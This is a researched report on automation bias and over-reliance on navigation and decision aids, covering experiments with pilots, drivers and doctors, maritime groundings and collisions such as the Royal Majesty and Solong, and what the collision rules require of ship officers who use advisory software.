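In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, because students in a laboratory have little at stake and little training. In one simulated flight, the automation displayed a false engine-fire message while the engine's other indications were normal, and every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

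This is a commission error, but a pilot might reasonably act on a doubtful warning, because an airliner can usually fly with one engine off, while an engine fire can destroy it. The pilots' later accounts are harder to defend on those grounds, because they were likely to "remember" cues that would have accompanied a real fire but had not been there. An officer interviewed after a collision could give a similarly sincere but mistaken account of what she checked.

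The researchers also made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But when Mosier and colleagues analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may tend to feel accountable. Either way, making an officer answerable for a collision will not necessarily make her check the system's advice.

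A ship's officer often has a lookout and an airline captain has a first officer, but adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's study of 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, a crew missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

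Skitka also varied the training. She told one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions, told a second that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors as well. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. None of the training reduced omission errors, and neither did adding "Verify" to every instruction. The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an event that the aid has missed.

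### More help, harder failures

The harm also depends on which part of the task the automation takes over. In the pooled results of eighteen experiments comparing different degrees of automation, people did better on routine work as automation increased (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance). But they did worse when the automation broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and they were less aware of what was going on (−0.29).

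The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the example of the crossing ships, that is the step from the warning setting to the recommendation setting. The officer is in the loop and legally makes the decision in both settings. But once the screen shows a recommended turn, she no longer has to work one out, and she may be less ready to do so if the program fails.

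Results varied between experiments, and some found no loss. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a plausible but wrong recommendation, so these figures do not measure how often people would follow bad advice.

### Drivers who have weeks to get used to it

Laboratory sessions rarely last more than a few hours, while an officer may use the same program for years. Studies of people driving partially automated cars give some idea of what happens over a longer period. These cars steer within their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver is on the loop, so these studies are about monitoring a system rather than deciding whether to take its advice.

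Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, studied 20 volunteers in the United States. Some drove a car that could keep its distance, and others drove one that could also steer. After a month, drivers using the car that steered were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Twenty drivers are too few to show whether this caused more crashes, but the change over the month suggests that testing people only on their first day with a system may understate the problem.

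Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, which partly automates driving. The drivers looked at the road less before they switched it off than afterwards. Part of that difference may arise because people often take over when the traffic needs attention. The study is therefore better evidence that drivers look away while Autopilot is on than of how much Autopilot causes this.

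### Attention goes where it seems useful

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already found a reason people stop checking. They asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and they had to catch any fault the automation missed.

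In one experiment, people watched for faults with the help of automation. For some of them, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation caught substantially fewer of the faults it missed than people with alternating automation did. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so high reliability alone cannot explain the result. People seem to have less reason to keep watching an aid that performs steadily, even at a mediocre level, than one whose performance keeps changing.

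When monitoring was their only task, participants were very efficient at catching the faults the automation missed, however reliable it was. They were therefore capable of the job, but they missed faults when they also had to steer and manage fuel, tasks that needed constant attention and visibly got worse without it. An officer who is answering the radio, plotting the next leg and filling in a log is in a similar position. The good performance when monitoring was the only task is less reassuring for an officer with nothing else to do, because a watch lasts much longer than the 30-minute sessions.

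### Mistakes are too rare to learn from

A good system makes mistakes too rarely for people to learn from experience when to check it. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, an officer who uses it 100 times has a 37% chance of never encountering an error. She would need about 300 consecutive uses without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%, and about 1,500 to be equally confident that it is no higher than 0.2%.

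An officer may not recognise every error the program makes. At sea, bad advice often does no harm because the other ship moves out of the way, as the Chalmers navigators did when their predictions turned out wrong. The officer then counts the encounter as another success for the program, so her record of its performance will look better than it should, especially if she has stopped checking its advice.

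Averages also hide the situations where a system is weak. With simple software, an officer can learn that small boats in heavy rain are a problem and look harder for them. This is harder when the weaknesses follow no pattern a person would expect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged": leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or reason about physical space. Such systems change quickly, and the software that advises a ship's officer is usually narrower. But wherever a system's abilities are uneven, an officer who sees it solve a hard encounter has learned little about how it will handle an easier one.

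### The advice influences what people look for

A person who does check may still test only the system's answer, without reconsidering the problem. If the screen proposes a turn to starboard, the officer's natural check is to look to starboard to see whether the water is clear. That could reveal a fishing boat, but not that slowing down would be better.

Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. In a study of a computerised diagnostic system, clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. Because they had already reached the right answer, a failure to think about the patient cannot explain these errors.

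People make similar mistakes with more recent AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers added errors to the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors scored an average of 73%, and the rest averaged 85%. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with the faulty suggestions did worse than they would have done alone. It does suggest that general training in AI leaves much of the problem in place.

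### Skills fade without practice

People can catch a system's mistakes only if they have enough skill to recognize the right answer. Both the Chalmers navigators and the Antwerp respondents worried that officers would lose that skill, or never acquire it, if a program did the work.

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is large enough to take the navigators' concern seriously.

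As an officer's skill at judging traffic fades, she also has more reason to follow the program when her judgment differs from its advice, because the mistake is more likely to be hers. Following it gives her even less practice. Eventually, deferring may be reasonable each time she does it, even though her presence on the bridge adds little protection against the program's errors.

### When is a check worth making?

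Nobody can check everything, so some rule is needed for deciding when to check. The simplest is to compare the expected loss with the cost:

Check when p × L > C

Here, p is the probability that the system is wrong, L is the average loss from an uncaught error, and C is the cost of checking. If the check catches only a fraction d of errors, the left side becomes p × d × L.

Suppose that a program's "no danger" reading is wrong one time in 1,000, and that an uncaught error costs $200,000 on average, including the many errors that turn out to be harmless. The expected loss is then $200 per reading. A compass bearing that takes a minute of the officer's time and catches 80% of errors is worth up to $160, far more than a minute of her pay.

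The cost of a check includes more than her pay, because she isn't watching other ships while she takes the bearing. If that minute carries a 1-in-500 chance of missing something else that costs $200,000, the check costs $400 and she should skip it. Checking can therefore be the wrong choice in the busiest waters, even though errors there are the most dangerous. A company that gives the officer a second job during her watch also raises C, so some checks are no longer worthwhile.

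The hardest value to estimate is p, the probability that the aid is wrong. After several hundred successes, an officer may estimate it as practically zero and, following the rule, stop checking. The average rate can mislead her even if she knows it exactly. An aid that is wrong once in 1,000 readings overall may be wrong once in 20 for small boats in rain, so she should check far more often in rain and could safely check less in clear weather.

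The officer and the company may also put different values into the formula. Checking takes the officer's effort and attention hundreds of times a year, while the shipowner, the insurer and the people on the other ship bear much of the loss from a collision. Someone who bears most of C and only part of L will check less than the others would want.

### A better aid can make a worse team

Improving an aid lowers p, which gives people a reason to check it less. Under some conditions, the reduced checking can outweigh the benefit of a lower p. The figures in this table are illustrative.

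| | Original aid | Improved aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the aid is wrong | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of those errors the person catches | 90% | 40% |
| Cases with an uncaught error | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The improved aid makes a fifth as many errors, but the person and the aid together let through 120 errors in every 100,000 cases, up from 100. The person would have to catch at least half of the improved aid's errors for the two to do no worse than before.

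Nobody has shown that people's catch rates fall this steeply when a ship's adviser improves, but a catch rate of 40% is plausible. In Skitka's study, students using an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce and resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions, although they had accurate instruments in front of them. Halving a program's error rate therefore may not halve the risk of a collision. To find out, the manufacturer would have to test the program together with its users.

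### Is complacency a fault, or only a label?

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers treating a missed failure as proof of complacency. A person with many instruments can look at only one at a time, and should look most often at those that change quickly or matter most. A very reliable system needs only an occasional glance. If it fails between glances, she will miss the failure even if she divided her attention in the best possible way. Moray and Inagaki argued that to show complacency, researchers must first work out how often she should have looked, and then show that she looked less often.

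This is a strong objection to any study that only counts misses. It applies to the 1993 experiment, because people who trusted a steady system less and steered worse would not obviously have done a better job. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) partly answered the objection with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They recorded which readings people opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis of a fault, and compared them with the readings needed to verify it.

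Skitka's results also provide a partial answer. If her aided students had looked away from the gauges to use their attention better elsewhere, they should have done better at the joystick task. However, their scores did not differ significantly from the other group's, and they rated the work as equally difficult. They may have benefited in ways nobody measured, such as feeling less tired later, but on the available evidence it is hard to call their choice optimal.

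In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the more basic criticism that words such as "complacency" relabel an outcome without explaining it. For example, an investigator may say that an officer missed a ship because she was complacent, when his only evidence of complacency is that she missed the ship. No evidence could refute this explanation, and it directs attention to her character rather than to her workload or the design of the bridge.

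Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a defence of these concepts, mainly situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can define and measure them separately from the outcome, and can use them to make predictions that might fail. The 1993 experiment provides an example for complacency. People caught fewer faults under constant automation when they had other work, but not when they had none, and a concept that only renamed the outcome would not have predicted either result.

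The reply works well for experiments, in which researchers control the workload and can track where people look, but less well for accident reports. After a collision, investigators know that the officer missed the other ship, but often have no record of where she was looking, how often she usually checked or what else she had to do. If they call her complacent without that evidence, Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies in full. The experiments also matter for blame, because they produced complacency in ordinary people by changing the automation and the workload, which manufacturers and companies largely control.

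### The opposite failure

People can also ignore a system they ought to follow, which researchers call disuse. False alarms are a common cause, and even a good alarm will produce many of them if the danger is rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 encounters are dangerous, and that an alarm goes off in 99% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. It will give about ten true alarms and 50 false ones, so an officer who silences it without looking will be right about five times out of six.

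The same alarm classified 95% of all encounters correctly, so its manufacturer could advertise it as 95% accurate while the officer regards it as a nuisance. A real example is the Conflict Probe, which warns US air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The probe "can exhibit very high or very low accuracy depending on the analysis technique", according to an FAA technical note.

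Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm will then miss more real dangers. False alarms make people slower to respond when an alarm sounds, and misses make them less willing to relax when it is silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) observed both effects in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by tracking where people looked while they flew simulated drones. An aid that was 60% reliable and prone to false alarms delayed their shift of attention to the system it monitored. An equally unreliable aid that was prone to misses drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, because they had to keep watching the system themselves.

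A few false alarms can be worth tolerating. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, found that an aid prone to misses harmed performance, while one that gave four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy. A missed conflict is usually much more serious than an unnecessary look out of the window, so an alarm set to avoid every false warning would annoy the officer less but put the ship at greater risk.

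Imperfect alerts can lead people to look more carefully. Alerts that were right 83% of the time helped pilots estimate how close another aircraft would pass when the alerts were correct, and did no harm when they were wrong. The alerts appeared to make pilots inspect the traffic data more closely. However, pilots underestimated the time left until the closest point of approach. On a ship, that mistake would tend to produce an early turn, which is usually safer than a late one.

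Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70%. If Skitka's students had kept responding to right and wrong advice as they did in her study, the aid would have stopped helping them at a reliability of about 80%. People might rely less on a worse aid, which would lower this threshold, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* warns that they may keep depending on an aid even when its reliability is below about 75%.

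People also make poor use of good aids. In McCarley (2020), participants decided whether a signal was present, with an aid that gave its own answer and an estimate of how certain that answer was. If signals were present half the time, an unbiased aid of this quality would be right on about 93% of trials. Participants gained much less from the aid than they would have if they had combined its judgements efficiently with their own, and less than pairs of people gained from each other. McCarley interpreted this as strong disuse of the aid.

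The same problem may help explain a pattern reported in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI. On tasks of judgement, the combined team tends to do worse than the AI alone. This can happen because people override good advice, so it does not show that they accept bad advice. The review is a preprint covering 60 years of very different systems, which gives little basis for predicting what would happen on a ship. But because people can override good advice, an officer who often rejects her program's recommendations is not necessarily exercising better judgement than one who nearly always accepts them. To compare the two, someone would have to check the cases in which each officer disagreed with the program and find out whether the officer or the program was right.

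## What do accidents at sea show about over-reliance?

After an accident, investigators can often establish whether the officer or the equipment was right. Their reports cover cases the laboratory studies could not, in which experienced seafarers had used the same system for months and a real ship was at stake. But when a ship under autopilot runs into a sandbank or another vessel, the officers may have trusted the equipment too much, or they may have misunderstood its settings, lacked training, been exhausted, or not been looking.

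### The Royal Majesty loses its GPS signal

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather, it ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose cable on the ship's GPS antenna.

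The cable first lost contact 52 minutes after departure and failed for good about 20 minutes later. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, or about half a knot, which is too slow for anyone on board to feel.

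The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second, and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch normally sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also sent the autopilot a code marking the positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read it. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed other equipment would check the code, while STN Atlas had assumed a receiver without a satellite signal would send blank or frozen positions.

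As a check, the autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so the positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the position from the GPS, so this check could not reveal the error either. The paper chart, the map on the radar screen and the autopilot therefore all used the same wrong position.

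The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

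### The signs that the officers explained away

As the ship approached the coast, the officers had several chances to notice the error. At about 18:45, a target appeared on the radar when and where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not see it because of glare on the water, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one.

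The second officer took over at 20:00 and shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to six. Soon after 20:30, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from them. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When he did not see the next buoy, he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

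Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed through it. Ten minutes later, the ship swerved and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar, set its range to 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. The ship grounded before the helmsman could turn it.

Knowing what the red lights were makes it easy to judge the second officer harshly. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and each sign had an innocent explanation. A rough calculation helps separate hindsight from what he could have worked out at the time. Suppose he began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the displayed position was wrong, and that being off course made him 50 times as likely to hear of high red lights and 20 times as likely to miss the buoy. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to 1 to 20 after the lights and become even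 after he fails to see the buoy.

These figures are only illustrative, but checking the Loran-C took just a short walk to the chart room. Odds of 1 to 20 that a passenger ship is in the wrong place easily justify that walk, so he should have made it more than an hour and a half before the grounding.

The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first among the probable causes. It also named the company's failure to train them, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It ruled out fatigue because the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before this one.

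The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on board, with no classroom or simulator training, so he had probably seen few of the ways it could fail. Earlier losses of the GPS signal had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm and made the radar map jump. The officers had apparently come to rely on that alarm instead of reading the receiver's screen. The depth alarm might still have warned them, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to zero, for use in harbour, when it should have been set to three metres.

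Over-reliance is a fair description of this accident because the second officer gave the GPS as his reason for dismissing a missing buoy, which is evidence beyond the grounding itself. The design and the training made his mistake easier to make. The false report to the master was a separate failure that better equipment would not necessarily have prevented.

### Electronic charts: the right position on an unsafe route

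Most large ships now navigate with an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship moving across a chart. The officer can enter a safety contour, a depth line that the ship should not cross, and ECDIS sounds an alarm if the ship is about to cross it.

Two ships ran aground off England because their routes were unsafe, although ECDIS showed their positions correctly. In 2008, the cargo ship CFL Performer followed a route across Haisborough Sand, a bank off Norfolk, and ran aground. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found that none of the ship's bridge officers had been trained to use ECDIS. Missing training is therefore the clearest cause, since people who do not know what a system can check may not realise that it has made no checks.

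The tanker Ovit grounded on the Varne Bank, in the Dover Strait, in 2013. An inexperienced junior officer had drawn the route straight over the bank, and neither the master nor the officer of the watch had checked it properly. The officer of the watch followed the route on the screen and took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground. The audible alarm was not working. The officers on Ovit, unlike those on CFL Performer, had attended ECDIS training, but the MAIB found that they still could not use the system effectively.

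The Ovit grounding is better evidence of over-reliance, because the officer kept following the display even though lights marking the bank were visible. However, the route on the display was wrong because a colleague had planned it badly, so the officer was trusting the colleague's plan at least as much as the equipment. An unchecked route on a paper chart could have led him onto the same bank.

Accidents cannot show how officers use ECDIS on ordinary days, so the MAIB and its Danish counterpart interviewed its users on board working ships. Their joint 2021 study found that officers greatly valued seeing the ship's position continuously but made limited use of many other functions. Alarms sounded so often, and were so often unhelpful, that many officers had found ways to silence them.

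ECDIS gives too many alarms partly because many electronic charts have contours only at certain depths, such as 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres. If a ship needs 11 metres of water and the officer enters 11, ECDIS uses the next deeper contour, at 20 metres. In shallow seas, the alarm then goes off in water that is deep enough. The officer can turn off the sound or enter 10 metres instead. Entering 10 stops most of the alarms but leaves a band of water in which the ship could touch the bottom.

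An officer may therefore trust the position ECDIS shows almost completely but hardly trust its alarms, because she has seen the position match the view from the window hundreds of times and the alarms go off for nothing about as often. Telling her to trust ECDIS less would not help with the alarms, which she already ignores. She needs alarms that are worth answering and a reason to check the position against another source.

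### Manawanui: an autopilot nobody knew was on

HMNZS Manawanui, a survey ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, struck a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and later sank. All 75 people on board survived. The navy's court of inquiry found that the crew had tried to turn the ship away from land without realising that the autopilot was still engaged. When the ship did not respond, they thought the thrusters that steered it had stopped working. The inquiry's full report, in 2025, also found deficiencies in training, planning and supervision.

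An autopilot had a direct part in this accident because the crew believed they were steering by hand while it was engaged. Engineers call this mode confusion. Over-trust is a poor explanation, since the crew wanted to steer by hand, and more scepticism about automation would not necessarily prevent the same mistake. Training crews to check the autopilot first whenever the ship does not respond to its controls would be more likely to help.

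The Royal Majesty's officers were also unaware of the mode their equipment was in. The NTSB proposed making the mode, and any change in it, obvious to the operator. That remedy applies equally to Manawanui, even though the Royal Majesty's crew trusted the automation too much and Manawanui's crew did not know it was in control.

### Solong and Stena Immaculate

On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was at anchor off the Humber estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. Solong was travelling at about 16 knots, and the impact caused an immediate explosion and fire. Mark Angelo Pernia, an able seaman on Solong, was at the bow and died. The master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge.

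Neither the Solong nor the Stena Immaculate had a dedicated lookout on its bridge, according to *MAIB interim report adds detail to Solong-Stena Immaculate collision, names lost crewman*. Crowley, the tanker's operator, replied in The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* that different watch requirements apply to ships at anchor. In its interim report, MAIB (2025) said its wider investigation would cover watchkeeping on both ships, manning and fatigue, the ships' condition and the use of the area as an anchorage.

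At his trial for gross negligence manslaughter, Motin claimed that he had identified the risk from eight miles away and planned to turn at one mile. *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports the defence's explanation that he then pressed the wrong button and failed to turn off the autopilot. If that were true, the collision would have much in common with the loss of Manawanui.

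The jury convicted the ship's master, Vladimir Motin, on 2 February 2026, but the judge still had to decide what had happened on the bridge to sentence him. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) rejected Motin's account and found it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for about 45 minutes and had not noticed the tanker until the moment of impact or just before.

Several facts led him to this view. For a full minute after the collision, Motin did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overload. He then described the accident to his chief engineer as though he had seen the tanker only at the last moment, and he told none of his crew about a steering problem. The autopilot button was directly above the one for manual steering, and he had used them for months without difficulty. By his own understanding of the ship, he also had time for an emergency stop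 half a mile from the tanker, but he left the engine at full ahead.

Baker did not treat any of these points as proof on its own, and he based his finding on what was more probable. He also considered the version he adopted less blameworthy than Motin's own, in which Motin knew he was about to hit a tanker and warned nobody. He sentenced Motin to six years in prison, and Motin must serve four before he is eligible for release on licence.

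Motin had also routinely sailed without a bridge watch alarm, which alerts others if the person on watch stops responding to it. In his sentencing remarks, Baker called this "complacency and arrogance", though he did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. He used "complacency" to mean disregard for a safety rule, not in the psychologists' sense.

The autopilot may have made the long lapse possible, because steering by hand would soon have required Motin's attention. But the autopilot held Solong's heading as it should have, and the judge did not find that Motin was relying on any system to watch for traffic. On the judge's findings, Motin was on the bridge but not keeping watch. The judge made no finding on whether fatigue contributed.

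### Investigators on people as monitors

According to Marine Link's *Tech Talk*, the MAIB warned in its July 2025 annual report that humans do not make good monitors and find other things to do when they have too little to occupy them. It added that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a problem. The silenced ECDIS alarms and the unused watch alarm on Solong both fit that last point, although the officers had better reasons for silencing ECDIS than Motin had for sailing without a watch alarm.

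Before the Royal Majesty ran aground, STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing "a faultlessly functioning system", and had suggested that the next step would be to automate the supervision too. The NTSB held that a person must keep the main responsibility for navigation and judge when to intervene.

The Royal Majesty accident shows a problem with each view. The ship's autopilot already checked the GPS automatically, but the check failed because both systems relied on the same compass and speed log. The human supervisors also failed, just as predicted in the manual. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree, which addresses both problems better than either general view does.

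Such a comparison could have revealed the position error on the Royal Majesty within hours. The officers expected the GPS and Loran-C to agree to within about a mile near Bermuda, and a drift of half a knot would exceed a mile in roughly two hours. An alarm at that point would have given the crew more than a day to find the loose cable, but the ECDIS study suggests they would have responded only if it had not sounded too often before.

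### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show how over-reliance happens, but not how often it happens or whether a system does more harm than good, because there is usually nothing to investigate when a system prevents an accident. If a collision-avoidance system prevents nine collisions and contributes to one, investigators will report only on the collision that happened.

They may also make over-reliance seem a larger part of officers' problems with equipment than it is. The NTSB quoted a paper by Rothblum and colleagues on a study of 100 marine casualties. In that study, inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% of the casualties and poor design to about a third. The most frequent problem was misuse or non-use of radar. Some of those officers would have been safer relying more on their equipment.

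Investigators also depend on what people tell them, because a ship's voyage data recorder does not show where the officer was looking. The Royal Majesty's chief officer described comparisons that are hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, and Motin described a manoeuvre that the judge did not believe. The chief officer may have been honestly mistaken, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire.

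None of these accidents involved AI advice. The equipment reported a position, displayed a route or held a heading, but did not recommend a manoeuvre to avoid another ship. The accidents are therefore good evidence that officers can stop checking a position or a route, but only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a program that proposes a turn. They also provide little evidence of how often AI advice goes wrong at sea. An investigator might not recognise that AI advice contributed to a collision unless the system had recorded what it displayed.

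Seafarers' own accounts could cover some of what accident reports miss. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, launched the STEER project with Lloyd's Register Foundation in 2025 to study how technology affects people at sea. *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, the first in a series of reports from the project, appeared in September 2026. The project collects successes as well as difficulties, so it could record times when a system helped an officer avoid an accident or an officer caught a system's mistake.

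In The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), a July interview, the project's leaders gave an early view of AI's role. They said that AI route optimisation was already in use on the bridge and that crews still had to assess its accuracy. Seafarers' responsibility had not fundamentally changed, they said, although systems now record more of their decisions and managers ashore can monitor their work in real time.

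The project started from the premise that people make excellent decisions when they have the right information and technology. The Royal Majesty is a difficult case for that premise, because the correct position was available in the chart room throughout the evening. The case also shows a limit of asking seafarers about their experience, because officers who plotted the GPS position on paper every hour could sincerely have told an interviewer that they checked the ship's position.

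## Who answers at sea when an officer follows the advice, or ignores it?

On a conventional crewed ship, the officer of the watch is responsible for the navigation, under the master's command, whether or not a program advised her. The international rules make no exception for bad advice from a machine. Ignoring good advice is also risky for her, because the rules require her to use the means available to judge the risk of collision.

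The officer's duties come mainly from the COLREGs, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), and the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW). Each country writes the rules in these treaties into its own law and sets the penalties. The analysis below is based on the wording of the rules, not on any court ruling about AI advice.

### What the collision rules require

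Rule 2 of the COLREGs says that nothing in the rules shall "exonerate any vessel, or the owner, master or crew" from the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution required by good seafaring practice or the circumstances. The full text appears in the Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (2012). Rule 2 does not list the maker of the ship's equipment, who may be liable under other laws.

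The second part of Rule 2 allows an officer to depart from the rules when special circumstances make it necessary to avoid immediate danger. If she could see that following the steering rules would cause a collision, she therefore cannot defend herself by showing that the program applied them correctly.

Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper look-out by eye and ear, "as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions. The words "as well as" mean that instruments cannot replace looking and listening. An officer who watches only the screen breaks the rule, and one who looks only out of the window may also break it if a working radar shows a ship in the fog. The word "appropriate" leaves room for judgement, because a program that relies on AIS, for example, is a poor means of finding small boats that do not transmit.

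Rule 7 covers how an officer decides whether a risk of collision exists. She must use all available means appropriate to the conditions, make proper use of radar if the ship has a working set, and make no assumptions "on the basis of scanty information". If there is any doubt, she must treat the risk as real.

That last requirement settles what the officer must do in some cases where her observations differ from the program's output. In the earlier example, a position error kept the program's alarm silent although the ships were on a collision course. Under Rule 7, a risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, so the officer has to act on a steady bearing and can never treat the alarm's silence as a reason to relax. If the alarm sounds but she sees nothing, she is also in doubt, and has to treat the danger as real until she has resolved that doubt.

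It is less clear how far "all available means" obliges an officer to use an advisory program. Rules 5 and 7 use the phrase for appraising the situation and determining the risk of collision, but Rule 8, which governs the avoiding action, does not repeat it. This suggests that an officer who ignores the program's warning about a ship is in a weaker position than one who heeds the warning but makes a different turn from the one the program recommends.

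Under Rule 8, her action must be positive and early, and it must let the ships pass at a safe distance. If circumstances allow, it must also be large enough for the other ship to notice. She must slow down or stop if necessary, including to gain time to assess the situation. She must also check carefully that the manoeuvre is working until the other ship is "finally past and clear". Her duty therefore continues after she presses "accept", and checking is particularly important if the program assumes that all the other ships will hold their course and speed.

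### The watch and the master's discretion

The STCW Code, which sets the detailed standards under the STCW convention, describes the officer of the watch as "primarily responsible at all times for the safe navigation of the ship" (reproduced in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards*, 2013). She keeps this responsibility even when the master comes onto the bridge, until he specifically tells her that he has taken over and they both understand this. She cannot hand the watch to a program in the same way, because a program cannot accept responsibility.

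Several of the Code's provisions are directly relevant to advisory systems. The officer must know the capabilities and limitations of all electronic navigational aids on board and "use each of these aids when appropriate". A collision-avoidance adviser is arguably one of these aids, which would strengthen the case that she should not leave a good one switched off. In clear weather, she must take frequent compass bearings of approaching ships. When using an electronic chart near the coast or in congested waters, she must check the ship's position by independent means.

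An officer can only know the system's limitations that someone has told her about or she has discovered herself. Even the Chalmers researchers did not get the details of AIM's algorithms, so an officer using a similar product could read the whole manual and still not know when the system tends to lose track of a small boat.

The Code also places duties on the people who organise her work. The master must ensure that the watch arrangements are adequate, taking into account the officer's experience and familiarity with the equipment. Nobody may assign her duties that would interfere with safe navigation. If a company gives her a lot of paperwork because the program is tracking the traffic, the company has contributed to any failure of the look-out.

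SOLAS regulation V/34-1, reproduced in the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025), forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" to prevent or restrict the master from making decisions that, in the master's professional judgement, are necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. According to shipinspection.eu, the International Safety Management Code adds that the company should state in its safety procedures that the master has overriding authority in these matters.

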